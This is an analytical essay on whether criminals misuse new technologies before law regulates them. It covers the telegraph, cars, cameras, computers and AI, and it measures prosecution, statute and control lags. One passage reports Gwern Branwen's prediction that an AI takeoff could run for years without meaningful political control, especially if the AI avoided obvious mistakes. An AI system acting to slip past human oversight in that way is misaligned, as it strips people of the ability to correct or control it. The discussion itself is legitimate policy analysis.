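# Are technologies misused before they are regulated? The record from the telegraph to AI

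## The claim and how it can be tested

New technologies give criminals new ways to steal, defraud, forge and intrude, and governments answer some of those crimes with new laws. A common view is that criminals always take up an invention first and the law follows years later. Five older technologies can serve as tests of that view: the telegraph, the automobile, the telephone, the photocopier, and the computer together with the early internet. People now make the same claim about artificial intelligence, where both the crimes and the laws are recent.

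People have complained about the misuse of new technologies since at least the time of the telegraph. In 1887 the Birmingham Daily Post found it "curious and saddening" that people so easily used each new discovery for bad ends, and remarked that telegraph frauds seemed to be common. Kisby Dickinson (2024) quotes the article in *Communications Technology, Crime, and Regulation*, a history of telegraph crime in Britain, as evidence that people worried about crime and new inventions long before the internet.

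Politicians and scholars still make this claim. Andy Biggs opened the US hearing he chaired, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), by remarking that criminals had begun to use AI, as they had most technical innovations. *When law finally arrives, technology already moved on* (Kulesza, 2026) adds the delay in regulation. It describes a sequence in which a technology enables serious harm, victims and advocates demand action, legislators and treaty negotiators draft rules, and states put the rules into effect, by which time the harm has changed. Peter German, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, repeated the saying that criminals are "always one step ahead" of the law (transcript on openparliament.ca). He then qualified this by noting that police had once despaired of cryptocurrency but have since learned to trace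 payments through the blockchain, the shared ledger that records them.

The strong form of the claim is that misuse always precedes regulation. The weak form is that targeted law, meaning law written to address the misuse of a particular technology, usually follows that misuse. People who assert the strong form often have evidence only for the weak one.

Neither is easy to test as it stands. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, observed that lawyers had described law as inevitably losing a race with railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet, and that hardly anyone had asked why the image fits. The image of a race wrongly treats "law" and "technology" as two objects, each at some measurable stage of progress. A historian can instead measure the time between particular events, but somebody has to decide which events count.

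### What counts as misuse, as regulation and as first

Misuse is the use of a technology to commit or assist fraud, theft, intrusion, forgery or abuse, whether or not a law prohibited it at the time. If only acts that were already illegal counted, misuse could never come before the law, and the claim would be false by definition. Accidents and nuisance belong in a separate count. A driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian does harm, and a legislature may well respond, but the driver has not used the car for any of these purposes.

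It is debatable how much a technology must contribute to a crime for the crime to count as misuse. Rose Bernard of INTERPOL, the international police organisation, holds in *Spotlight Cybercrime Innovation* that "the crimes are not changing" and that criminals are just using a new tool. Even if she is right, a fraud committed with a cloned voice can be dated, and it counts as misuse because the definition depends on what the criminal did with the tool and doesn't require a new kind of crime. In *AI crime*, Marie-Helen Maras (2026) divides the field into crimes against the machine (such as hacking), crimes using it (such as fraud), crimes in it (illegal content) and, possibly in future, crimes that autonomous systems commit themselves. Maras also points out that countries share no standard definitions or categories of AI crime, so two researchers could agree on the facts and still give different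 dates for when it began.

"Regulation" is the harder word to define. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the best tools for governing a new technology are general ones that long predate it, such as tort, contract and ordinary criminal law. If those count as regulation, the strong form of the claim is false whatever the cases show, because fraud was a crime before the telegraph existed. Kisby Dickinson broadens the term in a different way, treating regulation as rule making, monitoring and enforcement by businesses and other institutions as well as by the state. A post office's internal checks on its clerks would then count. Someone who counts only statutes that name the technology will date its regulation much later than someone using either of these broader definitions.

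Three narrower terms avoid the muddle:

- Existing law is law already in force when the misuse appeared, such as the law of theft, fraud or forgery.
- Targeted law is a statute or binding rule written to cover the misuse of that technology. An amendment that stretches an old offence to fit the new misuse qualifies.
- An advance rule is a rule on the technology made before anyone recorded the misuse in question, whatever the rule was for.

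A company's own safeguards are none of these, though they may turn out to be what stops the crime.

The distinction between existing and targeted law also helps clarify the complaint that law "lags". Bennett Moses separates the need for special new laws from three faults in old ones. Old laws may be uncertain in their application, cover too much or too little, or rest on a premise that no longer holds. Some of these faults can be fixed without a new statute. Kulesza recounts that courts in several countries spent years on whether cryptocurrency is property for the purposes of fraud law, and that the English High Court confirmed in 2019 that it is. Anyone looking only for a new statute would have missed that existing law had caught up with a new practice.

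The only available date for a technology's first misuse is that of its earliest recorded criminal use. The actual first misuse may be older.

### Three lags

Those definitions allow us to measure three intervals, each starting from the first recorded criminal use. The prosecution lag runs to the first conviction or sanction under any law, old or new. The statute lag runs to the first targeted law, and is negative if that law came before the first recorded criminal use. The control lag runs to a lasting, documented fall in the misuse.

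Suppose a company puts a new device on sale in year 0. Here is an invented history for it.

| Year | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The device goes on sale | None |
| 3 | Someone commits the first recorded fraud with it | The count starts |
| 4 | A court convicts a fraudster under the old fraud law | Prosecution lag: 1 year |
| 12 | The legislature passes a statute against fraud with the device | Statute lag: 9 years |
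| 15 | The frauds begin a lasting fall | Control lag: 12 years |

Much of the disagreement over whether law is slow comes from people citing different lags. For the same device, a prosecutor could point to a conviction within a year, while a campaigner could point to nine years without a proper statute. People still being harmed by it in year 14 might not care much about either measure.

The figures exclude the three years before the first fraud because the lags measure the response, not how quickly criminals act. Those years would still matter to a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare.

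If the legislature in this example had passed its anti-fraud statute in year 1, the statute lag would be minus two years. If it had instead passed a rule in year 1 requiring a licence to own the device, because the device sometimes caught fire, that would be an advance rule but not a targeted law, and the statute lag would still be nine years.

The control lag needs the most careful interpretation, because it does not show what caused the fall. In the example, the fall comes three years after the statute, but it may have happened because the maker redesigned the device in year 14 or because customers stopped buying it.

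A short prosecution or statute lag doesn't bring control either. "Pig butchering" is a fraud in which criminals court a victim online for weeks or months and steer their savings into a fake investment. Kulesza points out that each of its elements is already a crime across Europe. Yet police can't reach the people committing it. Compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos took an estimated $9.9 billion from such fraud in 2024, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, cited by Kulesza.

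Discussions of these three delays often include a fourth, separate one, between the arrival of new police technology and the rules on its use. Stephen Smith (2018), in *The Carpenter Chronicle*, describes a sequence in which criminals take up new tools, police develop investigative tools from the same technology, and legislatures and courts then adapt the law. Smith is concerned with this fourth delay, which is a matter of surveillance and liberty. A country could be slow to set rules for police technology and still convict fraudsters promptly.

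### What would refute each form

The strong form, that misuse always precedes regulation, is false if a legislature or regulator made a rule on even one of the five technologies before anyone recorded the misuse in question. One could reasonably count only rules about crime, since a licensing rule aimed at fires has no bearing on fraud. The claim would then cover only targeted law, and a single negative statute lag would refute it. Existing law doesn't count against either version of the strong form, since otherwise there would be nothing to test.

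The weak form of the claim allows exceptions. "Usually" means more often than not, so three counterexamples among five cases would refute it. A case is a counterexample if the targeted law came before the misuse, or if legislatures never wrote one because existing law, or something other than law, dealt with the misuse.

It would be a little surprising if the weak form failed, because legislators seldom know which misuse to forbid until somebody has tried it. The length of the statute lag and what happened to victims during it are more informative. A lag of one year and a lag of thirty both fit the weak form, but a government would draw opposite lessons from them. In the popular version, the law also arrives "years later", which a run of lags under a year would contradict even if the misuse came first every time.

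### What the evidence can bear

The five technologies are not a random sample. Historians and criminologists write about the telegraph and the computer in connection with crime because criminals used them. Nobody has written a similar history of the electric can opener, which Bennett Moses gives as an example of an invention that called for no change in the law. The sample also leaves out any technologies that governments controlled so early that serious misuse never began. Because this selection favours the claim, a counterexample is strong evidence against the claim's strong form, but five confirmations would be only weak evidence about technologies in general.

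Gaps in the written record push the other way. Apart from fraud and computer misuse, only about 36% of the crimes in the national crime survey for England and Wales were reported to the police by victims, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). About one fraud in seven and one computer misuse offence in fifteen reached the police or the national reporting centre in the year to September 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*. If all offences of each type were equally likely to be reported, the first on record would be, on average, the seventh fraud or the fifteenth computer misuse offence. Reporting is probably even rarer with a brand-new technology, because victims may not understand what was done to them.

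When the first recorded misuse is later than the actual first misuse, the measured lag is too short. If the first fraud with the invented device took place in year 1, and not in year 3 as recorded, the true statute lag was eleven years, not nine. A statute passed in year 2 would appear to predate the first fraud, though it came a year after it. A small negative lag is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers foresaw the misuse.

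Prosecution lags have a related problem. The earliest record of a crime is often the report of a trial, so the first recorded misuse and the first conviction can appear close together even if the misuse began much earlier. Kisby Dickinson found no criminal statistics for telegraph offences specifically, and worked instead from 167 newspaper articles published between 1845 and 1917, Old Bailey court records and the Post Office's own files. These sources over-represent crimes that somebody caught or complained about. A prosecution lag of zero may therefore mean only that nobody recorded the misuse before the arrest.

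Control lags are even harder to measure, because a lasting fall can only be dated from a consistent series of figures. The ONS has survey estimates of fraud and computer misuse only from the year ending March 2017. Police counts go back further, but the ONS regards them as "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". For example, the police recorded 10% more robberies in the year to March 2026, mainly because forces had improved the way they record robberies of business property. Recorded robberies of personal property fell by 9%. For the nineteenth century there is usually no series at all, and the most that can be said is that complaints died down.

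Some cases are also unfinished. If criminals began a misuse four years ago and no targeted law exists, the comparison has to include the statute lag as "at least four years". Dropping such cases would leave only the quick responses and make the law look faster than it is. This affects AI-enabled crime most, because few control lags there can have ended.

### Choosing the place and the first case

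Countries respond at different speeds to the same problem. In 2022, the Singapore High Court decided that cryptocurrency is property, three years after the English court did. A researcher who could pair the first crime in one country with the slowest statute in another could produce almost any lag, so the choice of country has to follow a rule.

For each technology, we use the jurisdiction with the earliest documented misuse among those whose records date both the misuse and the legal response. Every date in a lag comes from that jurisdiction. Other countries can serve as comparisons, with lags of their own. In a federation, the date of the legal response is that of the first targeted law, whether it was passed nationally or by the state where the misuse happened.

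The first case is the earliest one for which a source gives at least a year and describes what someone did with the technology. Attempts count, but warnings, rumours and predictions do not. Where sources disagree about the year, the lag is given as a range. A statute counts from its enactment, even if it took effect later. A treaty counts only once it is in force, which for now excludes the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The UN adopted it in December 2024, but in April 2026 it was still far short of the ratifications it needed, according to Kulesza.

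## The view that law follows misuse

Sociologists, lawyers and criminologists have each given reasons to expect law to come late, and their reasons are better than the saying that criminals are one step ahead. Some blame the delay on legislatures or the limits of foresight, others on the speed of invention or the people who design products.

### Cultural lag, Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

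The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the idea of cultural lag in 1922. He separated "material culture", such as machines and factories, from "adaptive culture", the laws and customs through which people adjust to material things. When machines change, laws that suited the old ones stay in force and start to do harm. The lag is the time until the laws fit the new machines.

Ogburn tried to measure one such lag. Before machine industry, accidents at work were few, and a worker injured through an employer's negligence could sue. Factories and railways multiplied the accidents, while courts accepted new defences for employers, such as the rule that a worker could recover nothing if a fellow worker had caused the injury. The eventual remedy was workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit. Ogburn judged that the United States needed it by some time between 1850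 and 1870. About 3.5 million men worked in American industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the death rate of the 1910s, roughly one per thousand, about 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. Most industrial states had compensation laws by 1915, so the lag was about half a century.

Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance can't explain the delay. Ogburn pointed instead to state legislatures that met only every two years, and to a conflict of interest between the workers who needed the law and the people who would have to pass it or pay for it. Workplace accidents are not misuse, but both obstacles could delay a law against fraud just as easily.

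Ogburn's idea was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, although critics attacked it as subjective. Their criticism is fair for the starting date, since 1850 to 1870 is Ogburn's opinion of when legislators should have acted. Someone less sympathetic to injured workers could have chosen 1900. The date of the first recorded crime is a less subjective starting point.

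The sociologist David Collingridge gave a different explanation in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow". *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes this passage but denies that it describes a true dilemma. If Collingridge is right, late law need not be anybody's fault, because even a legislator who sensibly waits for evidence will act late.

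The first half of the dilemma looks weaker for crime than for, say, pollution. Legislators can guess without decades of data that people will use a new method of payment for fraud. But a statute has to describe the conduct it forbids, and they can't easily guess what form the fraud will take.

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) also argue, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down, so the gap between them widens. They call this the pacing problem. As evidence of the acceleration, Marchant cites exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge, among other trends. An American air pollution statute illustrates the legal side of the problem, because Congress tied the duty to reduce ozone to a particular ozone standard even though the same statute required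 the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically.

In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland argues against waiting to make law until a new technology is nearly ready for the public. He says lawmakers who wait will have more to learn at once, and by then the technology may be "locked in", meaning so entangled with other systems that it is difficult or impossible to change. The contributors don't think the gap between technology and law is inevitable. Marchant suggests faster rule-making, laws that expire unless renewed, and compulsory periodic reviews.

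The evidence of acceleration is less relevant to crime than it seems. Computing power measures what machines can do, and doubling it doesn't double the number of frauds that existing law fails to cover. Peter French's foreword to the book also describes the start of the Luddite attacks in November 1811, when an armed gang smashed six weaving machines in an English village. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, which shows that a legislature could act within months when industrialists were the victims. This fits Ogburn's explanation better than Marchant's, although it isn't an example of statute lag, because the Luddites were attacking a technology rather than misusing one.

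### The crime harvest and the arms race

Criminologists have a more specific explanation for why misuse comes first. In *Gearing Up Against Crime*, Paul Ekblom (1997) describes a sequence he credits to Ken Pease, in which a new product arrives with little protection, a "crime harvest" follows, and somebody then adds security.

The sequence begins with designers, who picture a customer using the product as intended. Features that help the customer often help the thief too. A small phone, for example, is easy to carry and easy to steal. Clarke and Newman, introducing a 2005 collection on designing crime out of products, observe that manufacturers have resisted changes when the crime doesn't harm them directly. Car makers, for instance, long resisted calls for better security while vehicle-related theft made up a large share of all crime.

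Next, a few skilled offenders study the product. According to police lore that Ekblom repeats, car thieves would rent a new model to look for its weaknesses. On one model the central locking ran on compressed air, and thieves found they could open every door by placing a tennis ball with a hole in it over a lock and hitting it. The harvest comes when less skilled thieves copy a trick like that, which works on every car of the model because the manufacturer built them all the same way.

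The manufacturer then adds security, which is less efficient than designing it in from the start and does not protect products already sold. Ekblom put the half-life of Britain's stock of cars at ten years, so even a perfect new lock would have left about half of the older, vulnerable cars on the road a decade later.

Offenders respond to the new security, which is why Ekblom calls the process an arms race. The first remote car locks sent a single fixed code, and thieves used "grabbers" to detect and mimic it. Manufacturers then introduced codes that change after each use. The pattern is much older than electronics. The Greeks introduced silver coins in about 600 BC, and shortly afterwards someone made a forgery out of silver-plated bronze. Offenders can also adapt very quickly. Ekblom's later article *Future Imperfect* gives the example of a borough where burglaries rise within weeks of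 the introduction of wheeled rubbish bins, because burglars climb on the bins to get over walls and hide their loot inside.

This sequence does not involve a legislature. In the 1990s, criminals "cloned" American mobile phones, copying a phone's identity so that their calls were billed to its owner. Cloning cost the phone companies more than $800 million in 1995, and Clarke and Newman report that the companies virtually eliminated it by modifying their software. The crime harvest is therefore a good explanation of why misuse comes before *security*. It implies a control lag, but does not explain when a statute will be passed.

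The view that law follows misuse also assumes that legislatures are slower than criminals. Bowers and Johnson make this claim in *Facing the Future of Crime*, describing a "considerable asymmetry" between the speed of offenders and that of legislation. Their example is smart speakers and doorbells, for which the British government introduced two pieces of security legislation in 2023. They say such rules would ideally come before the products go on sale. But they describe only what could happen if somebody compromised these devices, and give no date for a crime, so their example doesn't show that the legislation came after misuse, only that it came after the products.

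Sam McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*, brings legislation into the account. McQuade divides crimes into three types:

- Ordinary crimes are familiar ones that clearly break existing law.
- Adaptive crimes are variations on ordinary crimes, using technology in a somewhat new way. Prosecutors can bring them under old law, with mixed success.
- New crimes use technology in a radically new way, and no law yet forbids the act as a whole.

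A new crime becomes adaptive as people copy it, and eventually becomes ordinary. McQuade measures the lag between when a new crime appears and when countermeasures arrive, using legislation as the sign that they have. This is close to the statute lag, but it excludes misuse that older law already covered.

McQuade also proposes a formula for the size of the resulting "technology crime wave":

M = (C × I × D) / (R × U)

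Here C is the complexity of the crime, I its intensity (the harm and public outrage it causes) and D its spread. R is how far people recognise it as a new crime, and U how well they understand it. If recognition and understanding both fell by half, the wave would be four times as large. A slow response would therefore allow much more harm, since offenders do most damage while the authorities are still working out what is happening. But McQuade reports no measurements for any of the five quantities, so the formula is a hypothesis and can't yet be used to estimate how much harm a late law allows.

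### Branwen's attempt to count the years

Few people who say that law is slow have collected data on how long it takes to respond. The writer Gwern Branwen tried to in notes from June 2013, and complained that nearly all the research concerned industries that were already heavily regulated. Branwen distinguished two periods that begin when a technology becomes feasible. Regulatory *delay* lasts until regulators permit the technology, and regulatory *lag* lasts until they react to it. Software needs little permission, so Branwen expected artificial intelligence to show lag rather than delay.

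The table gives Branwen's main cases, along with aviation, which a commenter on the notes suggested.

| Technology | Start of the count | Legal response | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and computer hacking | Free-call devices, mid-1960s | US federal computer crime law, mid-1980s | 20 years |
| High-frequency share trading by computer | Feasible in 1998 | No US statute by 2013 | At least 15 years |
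| Self-driving cars | Several complete a desert course, 2005 | Nevada law, 2011 | 6 years |
| Aviation | The Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | US Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 23 years |

Branwen concluded that governments respond slowly, on the timescale of political cycles. Branwen therefore predicted that an AI "takeoff", a period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable, could last half a decade or more "without any meaningful political control", particularly if the AI avoided obvious mistakes.

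Of these four, only hacking comes close to a statute lag. The others run from when a technology first worked to a law about safety or permission. The case for the Air Commerce Act rested on frequent accidents. Nevada's law let companies test self-driving cars and was not a response to any crime. If nobody had yet used such a car for fraud or theft, Nevada's law was an advance rule, and so evidence against the strong form of the claim.

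Choosing a different starting point can also change a lag by years. In the discussion of the notes, someone proposed counting the lag for drones from the first year a civilian could cheaply buy one usable for an assassination. The lag would then begin when misuse became possible, even if nobody had attempted it.

Branwen's material on high-frequency trading includes a very fast response. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in the "flash crash". On 10 June, 35 days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, published rules requiring a five-minute halt in trading when certain shares moved by 10% within five minutes. Branwen thought the commission's early rules did little about the underlying problem, and they covered only some shares. The lag is five weeks if counted from the crash to a binding rule, but more than fifteen years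 if counted from when high-frequency trading became feasible to a statute.

For AI, Branwen's half-decade is plausible if the technology causes no conspicuous disaster. After a disaster, the five weeks might be a better guide, at least to when the first rule would appear. Branwen concedes this in the proviso about obvious mistakes.

### Does a missing statute mean missing law?

People who argue that law follows misuse often treat the years before a targeted statute as if no law applied. Many lawyers reply that existing law already covers most misuse. McQuade concedes part of this by classing only "new" crimes as entirely outside existing law and considering them rare.

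Existing laws are also easy to overlook. McQuade's example of a new crime is the 1971 hijacking by a man known as D. B. Cooper, who took over an airliner and escaped by parachute. Congress had made aircraft piracy a federal crime in September 1961, after several hijackings that year, but McQuade states that no law against hijacking existed at the time of Cooper's. The 1961 statute did follow misuse, which fits the weak form of the claim, but only by months.

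Defenders can reasonably reply that a law can exist and still fail the people it is meant to protect, as Europe's fraud laws fail the victims of pig butchering. The injured workers in Ogburn's example always had the right to sue, and some states had amended the law in their favour. Yet in a New York study of 902 workers with temporary injuries, 397 received no compensation. The law may similarly fail people defrauded by a new method if the police don't understand the method or the courts can't fit it to an existing offence.

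### Do the examples include only technologies that went wrong?

Clarke and Newman note that only a small proportion of manufactured products promote crime. Suppose criminals misuse 50 of 1,000 new products, and targeted law comes late for 45 of those 50. A criminologist who studied only the misused products would correctly find that the law was late for 90% of them, even though late law was a problem for only 4.5% of all the new products.

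Defenders can accept both figures, because their claim is about technologies that criminals do misuse. The other 950 products needed no law against crime, so they aren't evidence of how quickly one would have come. Leaving out technologies that governments controlled early is a more serious problem. Nuclear weapons are a possible example. Branwen's notes exclude them because governments controlled them from the beginning, which made it hard to say what the lag would be.

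How much the missing cases matter depends on how common early control is. Ekblom knew of one business, telesales, that seemed to be waiting for credible protection against crime before expanding, and he called it a rare example. If he is right that such cases are rare, adding them would refute the claim that misuse always comes first, but not the weaker claim that it usually does.

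## The views that old law suffices and that there is no fixed order

Some lawyers hold that general law already covers most new crime, so a late statute, or the lack of one, does little harm. Other scholars hold that law and technology shape each other and that no single sequence recurs. Both groups reject the view that law simply lags behind technology. If the first group is right, courts everywhere should be able to convict the first offenders under old offences, whereas if the second is right, the outcome should vary between countries even when the technology is the same.

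### General rules and the law of the horse

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law, as a field of study, to "the law of the horse". Many legal cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them, but someone who read only those cases would understand little about contracts or negligence. Easterbrook's advice was to study general rules, and *Technological Mad Libs* (2017) quotes it in arguing that judge-made law can adapt to new technology. Early internet lawyers replied that the internet was so different in each of these general areas that it needed special treatment, according to Meg Leta Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*

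Easterbrook was discussing what lawyers should study, so the comparison doesn't show that old offences cover computer crime. Bennett Moses supports the view more directly in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), arguing that technology seldom causes legal problems and that older law usually applies without confusion. In 2001, for example, a Massachusetts court readily accepted that a sender's typed name could be a signature on an email, because courts had already accepted typed names on telegrams. Bennett Moses also repeats the legal scholar James Boyle's complaint that journalists would ask him for the "Internet angle" on ordinary crimes, when nobody would ask for the telephone angle if a murderer lured a victim by telephone.

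Gregory Dickinson makes the same argument about current technology in *Law Proofing the Future*. He says the law of assault applies whether a robber threatens someone with a sword or a 3D-printed gun. Similarly, under American common law, someone commits fraud if they lie about an important fact to make another person act, and that person reasonably relies on the lie and loses money. This definition doesn't mention the means of communication, so it covers a shopping website with a fake countdown timer just as it covers a dishonest letter.

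Dickinson even applies old law to false and damaging statements by AI chatbots. A defamation claim requires that the defendant was at fault in publishing the statement, but not that a human wrote it. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a libel claim over a telephone directory that had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson cites the case to show that a company can be liable for a mistake nobody intended.

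This argument works best for wrongs that the law defines by what happens to the victim, such as deception, which is the same wrong whatever machine is used. Offences that depend on physical facts, such as entering a building or carrying something away, are harder to apply to a computer. Dickinson accepts that new technology "very often" requires some legal innovation, but he expects judges to supply most of it by explaining how old rules apply.

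### The cycle of wonder, fear and legislation

Dickinson uses a recurring cycle to explain why legislatures keep passing special statutes even if general law works well. In this cycle, people marvel at a new technology, then fear what it will do to society, and then demand laws to restrict it.

One of his examples is the printing press. The Catholic Church at first called printing a "divine art" because it helped spread the faith. After printers spread Martin Luther's Ninety-five Theses of 1517 across Europe, the Church turned to controls, including papal approval for new publications and an index of forbidden books. The English Crown also welcomed the press at first, as a way to distribute laws and proclamations. When printers began to publish criticism of the monarch, the Crown licensed them and appointed censors to read books before publication. Printers and authors who disobeyed risked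 prison, fines or mutilation.

Dickinson presents this as an overreaction, and few people today would defend the censors. But the English case counts against the claim that old law suffices. The Crown already punished sedition, sometimes by burning people at the stake. By Dickinson's account this was no longer enough, because countless copies of a pamphlet could circulate before anyone caught the printer. Sedition law still applied, but the press had made sedition too common to control by punishing it afterwards. Fraud law could fail in the same way against a machine that lets one person attempt thousands of frauds a day.

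The elevator is a better example for Dickinson. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had an assistant cut the rope, to show that a safety brake would stop the fall. A New York department store installed the first passenger elevator in 1857 but removed it because customers were still too afraid to use it. When elevators later injured people, courts applied the ordinary law of negligence, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care. They also rejected requests to treat elevators differently. In 1880 a New York court refused to regard an elevator as a nuisance in itself, and in 1895 a Wisconsin court rejected the argument that elevators were "imminently dangerous".

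Legislatures nevertheless added detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, or just over two miles per hour. In 1901 Minnesota required operators to be licensed, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson thinks this must have pleased the elevator operators' union.

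Courts did apply general law here before legislatures wrote special rules, as Dickinson's view predicts. But the injuries were accidents, so the example is not evidence about crime. It is also weak evidence of panic. Dickinson calls the legal response "swift", yet the earliest elevator statute for which he gives a date is Minnesota's, 44 years after the department store installed its elevator.

The cycle implies that legislators responding to fear would sometimes forbid a crime before anyone has recorded it, making the statute lag negative. Dickinson also complains that lawmaking is slow, and treats this pacing problem as another reason not to rely on legislation. The two complaints are compatible because a legislature can rush out a statute and then leave it largely unchanged while people find new uses for the technology, as he thinks happened with the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

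Dickinson considers special statutes harmful as well as unnecessary. He borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to direct an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can collect it. By this argument, legislators would have to know how much risk each person will accept in return for convenience to write good rules for self-driving cars. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules on design and safety, but it is less persuasive against a criminal statute, because legislators can forbid a new kind of theft without knowing everyone's preferences.

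### Where old law runs out

Bennett Moses also thinks that old law usually works, and retells a joke by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because he knew of no law of churns. But there are exceptions, and Bennett Moses gives examples of the need for new rules and of each of the three faults in old ones:

- **People may need new rules.** Railways put workers and the public in new kinds of physical danger, and legislatures wrote safety laws in response.
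- **Nobody may be sure how an old rule applies.** Lawyers had to ask whether software was property for the purposes of theft.
- **An old rule may cover too much or too little.** After the invention of in vitro fertilisation, most jurisdictions had no criminal penalty for "stealing" an embryo, because the law couldn't treat an embryo as property with a fixed value.
- **The reason for an old rule may have disappeared.** California presumed from 1872 that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Courts had blood tests as evidence from the 1930s, but the state did not let such tests rebut the presumption until 1980.

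Many American courts fixed one such fault themselves by changing a rule of evidence. The older rule admitted a business record without its author's testimony only if, among other conditions, it was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update their records and discard the originals, so printouts didn't qualify. Until the courts changed the rule, a prosecutor could have lacked an admissible record of the crime even when the offence was clear and the defendant was guilty.

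Courts can also make mistakes when they stretch an old category. In *History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, Gregory Mandel (2007) argues that existing legal categories may no longer apply to new disputes, that the marvels of a technology can blind decision-makers, and that nobody can reliably foresee which disputes it will cause. *Guideline I* (2007), a blog post, illustrates the first point with two nineteenth-century lawsuits over telegraph messages that the companies had transmitted wrongly. Both courts thought the case depended on whether a telegraph company was a "common carrier", like a business that transports goods for the public. The post's advice is to ask why a category exists before extending it. A lost parcel usually costs its owner what the parcel was worth, but one wrong word in a telegram could cost a merchant a fortune, so a rule that suits parcels might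 not suit messages.

The best objection to the view that old law suffices is that Mandel's warning matters even more in criminal cases. Most of Dickinson's examples are civil cases, in which a court can extend an old rule and order the defendant to pay. A criminal court has less freedom to extend rules, because a fair system gives people notice of what is a crime before it punishes them. If embryos aren't property, a judge can't convict someone of stealing one just because the act resembles theft.

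Dickinson can reply that he accepts legal change if it is "rare, modest, and general", so a legislature could widen the definition of property in its theft law without writing a statute about embryos. That may well be the better policy, but by accepting it he concedes much about timing. An amendment that extends an old offence to cover a new misuse is still targeted law, and if the legislature passes it after the first theft, the law has followed the misuse.

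General drafting also has limits, as Bennett Moses shows with a hypothetical law on car brakes. A law requiring anti-lock brakes favours one technology. Requiring cars to stop within a certain distance is fairer to other kinds of brake, but would still forbid a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. The only wording sure to treat every future invention fairly would be something like "all must act so as to preserve human life", which would give manufacturers almost no guidance. Such vagueness would be worse in a criminal law, because nobody could tell what it prohibited.

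### Jones's test across countries

Crootof and Ard write in *Structuring Techlaw* that lawyers who study technology usually begin by looking for something "exceptional" about an invention or its use. Jones argues that this is a mistake. She disputes the theory that some technologies are so new that their features force the law to change. If that were true, she reasons, the same pattern should appear in every country that adopts the technology. People would use it in ways that strain the social order, courts would apply existing law and find it inadequate, and the country would then change its law. She looked for this pattern in the histories of several technologies, including cameras, computers and drones.

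**Cameras.** The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in an 1890 article, ten years before cheap cameras existed. The Kodak, which went on sale in 1888, cost $25, plus $10 to develop each roll of a hundred pictures. The one-dollar Brownie, the first camera meant for everyone, appeared only in 1900. In the usual American account, Warren and Brandeis were responding to the Kodak's threat to privacy, but Jones thinks they were reacting partly to an intrusive press.

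In France, the novelist Alexandre Dumas sued in 1867, 21 years before the Kodak, to stop a photographer from publishing pictures of him with his mistress. Dumas admitted that he had sold the rights, but the court held that he could withdraw his consent in order to protect his dignity. Britain took a third course and protected confidences between people who already had a relationship, however the information was recorded. Jones found that the snap camera drove virtually none of the changes in British privacy law during the twentieth century.

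**Computers.** Several European governments decided in the 1970s that automated records were a new danger. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law, which covered only automated processing. Sweden's 1973 law required permission from a government board to put personal records into machine-readable form. West Germany's 1977 act prohibited processing personal data unless a law allowed it or the person consented. An American government committee studied the same problem in 1973 and recommended safeguards for all personal records, whether on a computer or not. Congress passed laws on federal agencies and credit reporting, but no general one.

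**Drones.** American regulators banned commercial drones until they had written rules for them, and three states imposed their own moratoriums. Manufacturers complained that the country was giving up its lead. Britain and Germany saw little need for new privacy laws. The British data protection regulator added drones to its code for surveillance cameras, and Germany applied its existing rule against publishing a person's image without consent.

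Jones concludes from these histories that the relation between law and technology is "varied, messy, and political". She also argues that law influences technology. American law allowed a patent on the OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse engineered to develop cancer. Hundreds of animal patents followed and supported a large biotechnology industry. Canada's Supreme Court refused the same patent in 2002, although the two countries' patent laws are worded almost identically.

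### Does variation rule out a usual order?

Jones makes a good case that a technology doesn't determine the content of the law, but that doesn't mean events have no usual order. Sweden and the United States wrote very different laws about computer records, but both could have done so after someone had misused such records. Jones writes mostly about privacy and doesn't date the first misuse of any of these technologies, so her histories can't settle whether misuse came first. Her camera example is also weaker than it seems, because Warren and Brandeis only proposed a change in a law journal article, and American courts turned it into enforceable rights later.

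The Swedish permit and the American drone ban are more useful examples, because both governments restricted a technology without waiting for each particular abuse to occur. Either would count as an advance rule for any misuse first recorded after it, although neither was aimed mainly at fraud or theft.

A defender of Jones could reply that the supposed order depends on what people count as a new technology. Hobbyists were flying remote-controlled model aircraft around music halls at the end of the nineteenth century. If a drone is a model aircraft with a camera, its history could start more than a hundred years earlier than if it is a new kind of robot. In Britain, where the regulator treats a drone as one more surveillance camera, officials might not record its misuse as drone crime.

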